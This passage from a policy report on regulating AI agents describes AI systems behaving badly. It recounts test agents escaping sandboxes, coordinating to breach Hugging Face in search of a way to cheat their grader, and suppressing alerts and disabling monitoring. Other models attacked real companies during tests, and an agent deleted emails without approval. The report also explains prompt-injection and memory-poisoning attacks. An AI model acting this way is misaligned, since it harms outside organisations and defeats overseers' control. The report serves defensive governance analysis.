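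In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described a similar loss of control over OpenClaw. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to keep going, and by Yue's account this removed the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue, unable to stop it by phone, had to run to the computer.

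Both users had given the right instruction, but both agents had permission to delete. A better model might have obeyed Lemkin. In Yue's case, the surrounding software had dropped the instruction from the model's input, so no model could have obeyed it, and the agent's author was better placed to help than the model's developer. Yue called it a rookie mistake, and a user can give an agent less access to an inbox. But if someone whose job is to keep AI under control can make that mistake, so can an accounts clerk at the building-supplies firm.

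### What companies disclose about 30 agents

Replit and OpenClaw could be unusually careless cases. The *2025 AI Agent Index* is a better guide to ordinary practice because Staufer and colleagues chose products by fixed rules. A product had to work independently enough to count as an agent and meet at least one test of importance: heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill, and suited to general tasks. Thirty of the 95 candidates qualified.

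For each product, the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information, such as which model it used, when it asked for approval, how a user could stop it, and who had tested it. They relied on public documents and did not test the products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

The index shows that outsiders can learn little about the agents' safety. The researchers found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published ability scores, often without equivalent scores for safety. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent for which the researchers could fill in all eight safety fields.

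These figures measure disclosure rather than safety, since a company may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. That distinction matters less for deciding what to govern, because neither a firm choosing an agent nor a regulator can rely on tests it can't see. The researchers warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure both. They also see an advantage in the industry's dependence on a few models, because evaluators can concentrate on those.

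Responsibility is also divided between the companies that sell agent-building tools and the businesses that use them. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that businesses use to build their own agents. Because HubSpot can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model, each can reasonably expect the other to have checked whatever part fails.

### How many organisations use agents, and with what permissions

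Figures on adoption are much weaker than the publicity suggests. Staufer and colleagues say there is no clear answer to basic questions such as where agents are deployed. In McKinsey's survey, 62% of respondents reported at least experimenting with agents, but only 23% said their organisations were scaling one up somewhere in the business. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, and its survey predates OpenClaw, so the survey is a poor guide to late 2026.

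The number of skills on ClawHub is a more recent sign of the trend, though only for one agent. Xiong and Zhang found that it nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June. New listings then slowed sharply. Users had downloaded skills about 62 million times by June, but downloads measure interest rather than use, and the most popular tenth of skills accounted for nearly half of them.

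The evidence on permissions is somewhat better. Eight of the 13 agent products for businesses in the index can update customer records. Six of the 30 products in the full index can run without human involvement once an event such as a new email triggers them. Some products ask for approval before sensitive steps, such as payments or changes to files. Four autonomous agents have no documented way for the user to stop them.

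Among the OpenClaw add-ons, or skills, that Xiong and Zhang could read, 58% contained text about running commands on the computer and 57% contained text about using the network. The researchers caution that a skill can do more on some computers than on others, because the owner's settings determine what the agent can access. A skill that runs commands can do far more damage on a machine that holds a firm's payroll than on a spare laptop.

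### Adoption is not harm

A supporter of the model-first view can accept nearly all of this and still deny that agents need their own rules yet. People often adopt risky technology without disaster, and much of the known damage from agents was small or reversible. Lemkin recovered the database, OpenClaw's developers fixed the serious flaw before its public disclosure, and ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills. Xiong and Zhang themselves describe the marketplace's growth as a burden on reviewers, "not demonstrated insecurity".

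Existing law also covers much of the harm. Stealing passwords is a crime whether the thief uses an add-on or a fake email from a bank. If the building-supplies firm's agent leaks customers' addresses, data protection law can apply to the firm just as if a clerk had leaked them. A customer who loses money because the firm gave an agent reckless access may be able to sue for negligence. A special law on agents would add little in these cases and would not have deterred criminals who were already breaking the law.

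Governments can also restrict agents without waiting for a new law. In March 2026, less than four months after OpenClaw's first release, Chinese authorities told state agencies, state-owned companies and banks to limit their use of it. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology centres were offering support to businesses that built on it. The speed of the restriction is some evidence that governance can keep up, at least where a government only has to instruct its own offices and companies it controls.

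The objection is strongest for accidents like Lemkin's, where the person who gave the agent access also suffered the loss and noticed it at once, and weaker for theft. Nobody has counted the people who lost passwords to ClawHavoc, and a thief may use a stolen password months later, when the victim has no reason to connect the loss with a skill. Removing the skill from ClawHub doesn't undo the theft. Courts can punish the thief only if someone identifies the person behind a week-old account, and OpenClaw's licence, like that of most free software, disclaims liability for damage.

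Some attacks on agents could also build up over time. OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory of earlier work. Palo Alto Networks researchers quoted by The Hacker News warn that an attacker could plant several harmless-looking fragments in that memory and have the agent combine them into an instruction later. A user who checked each message would see nothing wrong. The researchers are describing a possible attack, not reporting one that happened.

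The evidence that early practices become hard to change is mixed. In August, OpenClaw 2.0 brought improvements that no law required. TechSpot reports that it keeps passwords out of the model's input, shows where an add-on comes from before installation, and can restrict which files the agent reaches. But sandboxing, which confines the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, was still off by default seven months after the first serious flaw became public. Developers have an obvious reason to leave such a setting off, since turning it on could break tasks that users have already set up.

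Waiting from January until summer certainly made the marketplace harder to review. If a person needed ten minutes to check each skill, checking the 2,857 skills that Koi examined would have taken about 480 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work. Checking the 65,175 skills listed in June would have taken about 10,900 hours, or more than five years. The share of malicious skills fell during that time, so the delay did not make the average skill more dangerous.

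The case for acting early is therefore stronger for regulating marketplaces and default settings than for regulating everyone who uses an agent. One argument for starting with models is that there are few places to act, and this is also true of marketplaces and defaults. ClawHub is a single marketplace, and one project sets OpenClaw's defaults, so requiring publisher verification or having the sandbox on by default would reach far more users than inspecting individual firms.

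## The Hugging Face breach and other escapes from tests

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Unlike OpenClaw, these agents had no outside users. Supporters of the model-first view can cite the models' capabilities, while supporters of the deployment view can cite the systems the agents were able to reach.

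Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published in August. OpenAI wrote one. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at the company's offices. Two of them work for METR. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was one of the two that took part in the attack, and the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them, so their numbers are good estimates rather than exact counts.

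### The isolation that OpenAI intended

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag". OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with one another. They could run code and install software packages from an internal server that kept copies of public packages. These were narrow permissions for agents that had to write programs. The weak point was the package server, which all the agents shared.

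About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it.

### From the first warnings to the break-in

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed part of this. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing three days later. The managers responsible for security incidents still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

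| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through another flaw in the package server and start a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shares them |
| 11 | Agents read files on Hugging Face's live system, then run commands on it |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator access to parts of the system; many of them, including the main organisers, stop for unknown reasons |
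| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–20 | OpenAI investigates an alert from another test and finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI makes this public |

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the server programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one of these programs. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

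Hugging Face noticed the breach first. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach only after agents in a separate test, running on a different unreleased model, took control of some of its research computers and set off an alarm.

### Why the agents attacked

Many ExploitGym tasks seem to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had few options other than looking for a way to cheat.

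Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, hoping to find records of other test runs there. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have cheated and got full marks by handing in the flag, without attacking Hugging Face.

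The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined the attack because they expected it to help the group's search for a cheat and because they tended to help one another. Of 533 agents already using the board, more than 90% took part. Vaid later found the same readiness to follow other agents in experiments with a much simpler task.

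Training probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found in its records that models had sometimes earned rewards for getting into parts of a system they weren't meant to use, and that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained the model while agents could still use the earlier message board and reach the internet. A fault in the model's surroundings during training evidently helped shape its behaviour, so it is hard to attribute the breach to just the model or just its surroundings.

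### A model outside both sets of rules

A review before release would not have prevented the break-in. In its first statement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release", which suggests that a review would have come too late. OpenAI wrote in its August report that it never intended to release the model, in which case a review timed to release would never have happened.

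The government cleared GPT-5.6 Sol for a broad launch three days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's system. Wijk and colleagues think the filters on the public version would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had switched them off for the test. The model was therefore more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands, and a review of the public version would have missed the difference. Protecting the weights from theft would not have helped directly either, because nobody stole them.

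Rules for deployers would have failed for a different reason. They are written for customers such as the building-supplies firm, and no customer had deployed these agents. OpenAI was both developer and deployer. It could also have argued that a test isn't deployment, since the agents were doing no work for anyone.

OpenAI's own policy had a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight. The July break-in arguably involved that kind of risk, but OpenAI decides which cases count and could exclude a routine test.

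### Two ways to cover internal deployment

Supporters of the model-first view can answer by widening model security to include everything a developer does with a model before release. The defences RAND recommended against theft would already partly cover this, since an isolated network makes it harder for a spy to copy the weights and for an agent to get out. Only a handful of companies would have to comply, and an inspector could check their networks without waiting for a finished model.

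Supporters of the deployment view can answer that limits on permissions should apply wherever an agent runs, including in its developer's laboratory. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to justify giving so many agents access to the same server with the same credentials, keep records clear enough to show that agents were communicating, and give someone the authority to stop them.

In practice the two answers would require many of the same measures. They differ in whom they cover, which matters when a developer hires someone else to build or run its tests.

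The breach also exposes a weakness in relying on permissions. OpenAI had limited what its agents could do, and they broke through the software that enforced the limits. The building-supplies firm's block on payments to new accounts likewise works only if the agent cannot hack the payment system. A mediocre model almost certainly can't, but one that finds unknown flaws by itself might. Someone therefore has to test a model's hacking ability before anyone can tell how strong the controls around it need to be, which is a good argument for keeping model testing among the first priorities.

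Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar applied the same lesson to Anthropic's later disclosure. The shared credentials and the alert that staff dismissed in June support this reading, as both are familiar failures. But OpenAI drew the further lesson that no single control is safe to rely on when many agents can search for gaps at once and share what they find. It now wants several independent barriers, so that agents would have to defeat all of them.

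No barrier would have made up for the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Officials who want to regulate internal deployment also need to decide who must stop a test and what evidence would require them to.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model entered real organisations' systems during tests. In August, the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

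All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to break out to reach the internet.

The models' next actions varied considerably. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort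 its task.

In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to bad conduct by the models, but it withdrew that judgment after a longer study. Its researchers restarted the recorded runs from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

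Anthropic named two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. By biased reasoning, it meant that a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done and no cooperation between agents, in contrast to the events at OpenAI.

The test setup explains how the models could reach real systems. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's tests had been isolated as intended. The instructions also didn't state which systems the models were allowed to attack. But the models' own behaviour explains why one stopped by itself while another went to great lengths to publish malware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which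 had deliberately given it internet access. Because that access was intended, a misconfiguration can't explain those actions.

Newer models behaved better but still need isolation. In a staged repeat of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

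Software around the model would have caught most of the behaviour. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that nothing was real. A safeguard that relies on a model's own account of its actions can repeat the model's mistakes.

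Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). Four leading developers have now been affected, so carelessness at one company is no longer a good explanation.

A law that applied wherever an agent runs would have covered the misconfiguration involving Anthropic's partner, but a law limited to the security of developers' own servers would not. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

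### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped running its research models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work piece by piece. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

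Another pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

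| Change at OpenAI | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Training without live internet access, in stronger sandboxes | Surroundings |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions during training and tests | Surroundings |
| Automatic stops and a 35-second halt | Surroundings |
| Training that discourages cheating, deception and unauthorised access | Model |
| Alignment tests for models that stay inside the company | Model |
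| Written safety documentation before a frontier training run continues | Both |

Most of the immediate changes are to the agents' surroundings, probably because a company can disconnect a network faster than it can retrain a model. OpenAI has some evidence that surroundings make a large difference. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its coding product uses, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The company also calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

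OpenAI produced both results itself after the event, when it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check OpenAI's safeguards. Monitoring can also fail. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

A fast halt would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call saw no need to stop anything. A new rule for the most serious alerts most directly addresses that mistake. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, whereas in June doubt counted in favour of carrying on.

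The last row of the table refers to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, since each new level of ability can bring unpredicted behaviour. Such documentation would at least make a developer describe the model and its surroundings together before considering release.

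OpenAI reports that these measures have significantly delayed its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that takes such measures alone has a reason to scale them back when a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI has also promised to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, but Fortune noted in July that this promise is voluntary, not legally required.

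### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and will presumably cite the ignored warnings from May and June to support that claim.

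The suit also relies on state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the public accounts of what happened in July cover only a small part of what regulators would need to see.

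These laws are useful here because they don't depend on whether OpenAI had released the model or a customer had deployed it. Officials can easily lose track of whether a model was released. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a joint demand by 15 states. It describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, although the model behind most of the attack never left the company.

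A lawsuit is also a limited way to govern internal deployment, because it comes after the harm, may take years to decide, and would lead to an order that binds only OpenAI. Two members of Congress proposed a more general duty on 23 July, in a bill that would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

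OpenAI replied to California that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support that reply. But a problem these companies share is a better argument for a rule that binds them all than for letting each choose its own safeguards.

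## Official guidance for organisations that deploy agents

Most organisations that deploy agents lack specialists like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, who could rebuild the systems around their agents after the two companies' incidents. In 2026 several governments published advice for these organisations on what an agent should be able to access, who should approve its actions and how quickly to give it more responsibility.

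### Five kinds of risk

On 30 April the NSA (2026) announced guidance that it had written with CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the guidance document, sorts the risks into five kinds and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Kind of risk | The agencies' example |
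|---|---|
| Privilege: the agent can do more than its job requires | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses, then approves payments in the agent's name. |
| Design and configuration: the owner set it up insecurely | A customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who controls an add-on uses the old approval to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. |
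| Behaviour: the agent acts in ways its owner did not intend | An agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs, because an insider outside the IT team asked it to. |
| Structural: connected agents and tools spread faults | Agents hand each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, accept each other's invented results and then pick a malicious tool. |
| Accountability: nobody can trace a decision | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused the mistake. |

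The procurement agent resembles the one at the building-supplies firm. Security specialists call this attack a "confused deputy", in which someone with little authority gets a trusted program with more authority to act for them. The logs then show a trusted agent approving payments as usual, so the fraud takes longer to notice. In the agencies' scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at the start, and other agents gradually came to depend on its output. Early practice could become hard to change in this way, although an invented scenario is not evidence of how often that happens.

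Better models would help most with the behaviour risks, such as agents deceiving their owners or finding harmful shortcuts. But even without a better model, the organisation in the example could have protected its firewall logs by denying the patching agent permission to delete them.

### Identity, privilege, monitoring and approval

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, backed by a cryptographic key that other systems can check. The organisation should keep a register of its agents, and its systems should refuse any agent not on it. Keys should expire when a job ends, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless.

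Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its current task requires. The agencies recommend checking this access at each request, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date an hour later. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

Monitoring should cover the agent's tool calls, reasoning and privilege changes as well as its final output, and the agent should not be able to alter the logs. The agencies concede that these logs are long and repetitive, which makes it hard to find the entries that matter.

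The agencies want the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, to decide when human approval is required. They want these people to require it wherever an error would be serious or hard to reverse. An agent that made this decision itself could fail to ask for approval when it was needed.

They also advise organisations to manage all this within their existing cyber security arrangements. A firm that already controls which employees can make payments can extend those controls to an agent, and a government can build on its existing regulators and auditors.

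### Going slowly first

In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents in stages, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Their introduction is stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A firm following the conclusion could eventually let an agent make payments, which the introduction would probably rule out. The agencies also suggest asking whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is needed.

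In July the Australian agency gave similar advice to organisations that use agents for cyber defence. It said they should increase the agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

This rule about starting slowly resembles the one at the centre of the model-first view, but it applies to the deployer instead of the regulator. A deployer that starts narrowly limits the damage its agent can do while the firm learns, whereas a regulator that starts narrowly leaves firms outside its task free to give agents any access they like in the meantime. The rule can help even if the regulator doesn't understand every agent. But each firm learns separately, so others may not learn from its mistakes unless somebody collects reports.

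### Singapore's framework

Singapore had published its own guidance in January. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), draws on comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, asks deployers to assess and limit the risks before they start, make named people accountable, put technical controls in place, and give users the information and training they need.

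IMDA prefers restricting an agent's permissions over giving it instructions, so a deployer should block a tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can sort tasks by risk. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went to the agent alone, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposed a fix and an engineer had to approve it. The agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes.

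Unlike the five countries, Singapore does not confine agents to low-risk work. IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the risk that remains after its precautions is tolerable, and its examples include a payroll agent. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the head of human resources issues the agent a new authorisation each month that lists the employee records it may use and caps the total it may pay out. The salaries and bank details stay inside isolated hardware, which blocks any action outside the authorisation. The agent sees only reference numbers, so it has no bank details to leak. Few employers could copy this arrangement by themselves, but it suggests that limiting what an agent sees can make a sensitive task safer. A flat rule against sensitive tasks would discourage this kind of redesign.

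IMDA is more cautious about agents with loose defaults. It advises organisations against using OpenClaw with its default settings in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

The framework divides the supply chain into model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, the companies that build finished agents, deployers and users. The deployer remains accountable for what its agent does. It should use contracts to set out who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and should ask suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. If a supplier won't provide enough control, the deployer should find another supplier or limit what it uses the agent for.

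Developers therefore take on duties mainly because their customers demand them. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but the building-supplies firm will probably have to accept the AI company's standard contract. It can still decide how much access to give an agent that it can't fully inspect. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

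IMDA also says more than the six agencies about how reviewers can stop catching mistakes. People who see an agent get things right for months tend to approve its requests with little scrutiny. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. A reviewer who never rejects anything may be supervising an excellent agent, so the firm also needs to check some of the approved actions.

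Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, followed the gradual approach itself. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two coding agents, for use only on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and a list of approved connections before starting to extend access to other agencies. It also dropped some controls that were too cumbersome and let agents run certain commands in a sandbox without asking each time. GovTech could change its early practice within months because it controlled the whole rollout and because loosening a tight rule rarely breaks anything. A firm that starts with broad access has to tighten its rules later, which is more likely to cause disruption.

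### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In the United States, CAISI, which also tests frontier models before release, is responsible for the work on agent standards. It asked for comments on agent security in January 2026 and announced a wider programme on 17 February in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agent security and identity.

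The January request covered how threats to agents differ from those to ordinary software, how they vary with the way an organisation deploys an agent, which controls work, and what information developers should give people who build on their models. Replies were due by 9 March. A separate paper from another part of NIST dealt with how an agent proves its identity and how another system can verify what the agent has permission to do. CAISI also planned sessions from April with people in health care, education and finance about what was stopping them from adopting AI, especially agents.

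CAISI aims to encourage adoption and does not plan to police it, and its standards will be voluntary. Its acting director, Austin Mayron, told a panel in February that NIST had never been a regulator and that CAISI wanted to hear from industry before deciding which problems to work on, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026).

Progress on agent identity has been slow. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a working demonstration of how to identify agents and control their access was meant to follow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November, describes that project as still at the planning stage. CAISI has published research in the meantime, including its analysis of the hijacking competition. But six months after the five countries told organisations to give every agent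 a verifiable identity, NIST had not yet shown them how to do it with existing standards.

### Where the replies to CAISI disagree

Most respondents to CAISI agreed that identity and access need work. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, calls managing them a significant challenge. Three think tanks disagreed about what causes most failures and whom the government should press to prevent them.

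Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They argue that two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks, so risk is not a property of the model. They list ten features of a deployment that affect risk, including how trustworthy the agent's inputs are, what it has permission to do and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They also consider it essential, though not sufficient, for developers to train models that resist attack and behave honestly.

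Hayum and colleagues expect that most users won't configure security if it is left to them, so they argue that developers should build safe settings and approval points into their products. They also warn that approvals can create an illusion of oversight, as when a person sees only three of an agent's 50 actions.

Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) give less weight to the model in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). They argue that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do, but they offer no count to support "most". The claim fits the procurement scenario well but the Hugging Face breach only partly, because OpenAI's agents broke through limits that the company had set.

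Siskind and colleagues would start from the worst thing an agent could do and design the system so that it can't happen. They want NIST to update its existing security standards, and they point out that when NIST extended its secure software guidance to generative AI in 2024, it covered models but not how organisations deploy and operate agents. By early 2026 federal agencies were already deploying agents while NIST was still writing the controls for them, a small example of how deployment can get ahead of guidance when the guidance starts with models.

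FDD also wants the updated standards to be compulsory for anyone selling agents to the federal government, while CNAS mostly asks CAISI for research, shared definitions and voluntary guidelines. FDD's purchasing rule would be easier to enforce, but it would affect the building-supplies firm only if vendors gave all their customers the version they had built for the government.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes two other proposals. It calls for a common system of credentials, in place of each developer's own programme, for deciding who can use the most powerful hacking abilities. It also calls for supervising agents while they run and reporting near misses, such as an attack that a control blocked. The foundation argues that an agent can go wrong even when its credentials are valid and its permissions legitimate,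 which partly answers the FDD. If that's right, careful permissions leave a risk that only monitoring can catch.

A fourth reply, the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, covers both models and deployment. It asks for security standards for frontier developers and for organisations that use agents, along with research on reliability.

### An agent that pays invoices

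The building-supplies firm's agent started with access to the mailbox and payment system, the head clerk's login and an instruction to deal with invoices. It would lose much of that access if the firm followed the guidance.

| What the agent could do at first | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| Sign in as the head clerk | Sign in under its own identity, with a key that expires after each job |
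| Read the whole mailbox | Read the invoice inbox, purchase orders and supplier list |
| Email anyone | Send standard replies to known suppliers and draft everything else |
| Add suppliers or change their bank details | Point out that an invoice doesn't match the list |
| Pay any amount to any account | Prepare payments and, after a trial period, make small ones to listed accounts |
| Delete emails and records | Ask a person to delete them |
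| Install add-ons, start other agents or widen its own access | Use the tools on an approved list |

The agent would need a clerk's approval to:

- pay an account that is new or has changed;
- pay more than a limit set by the firm;
- pay an invoice that doesn't match an order or is far above the supplier's usual bill;
- send a message to an address the firm hasn't dealt with before.

Under the six agencies' stricter wording, the agent would only prepare payments, and a clerk would release each one. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need it.

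Suppose the model follows the hidden instruction in the fraudster's invoice. The payment software compares the account number with the supplier list, finds no match and holds the payment. The clerk gets a short note that the account differs from the one the firm paid last month. Because the agent has its own login, the log also records that the agent, not the head clerk, requested the payment after opening that email.

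Ordinary code has to do the comparison, since a second model could fall for the same trick. Hayum and colleagues describe a similar check on email addresses and explain its limits. A program can easily check an account number against a list, but it can check much less in a paragraph of free text. If the hidden line told the agent to describe another customer's discount in a reply to a known supplier, the payment controls would not detect it. The firm therefore limits the agent to standard replies.

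These controls take staff time. If the firm receives 400 invoices a month and 50 need approval, at five minutes each, a clerk spends a little over four hours a month on approvals. Approving every payment would take about 33 hours, and the agent may no longer be worth buying. The firm can reduce this time by raising the approval limit as it gains confidence, but each increase also raises the amount a successful fraud could take.

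### Voluntary advice and small firms

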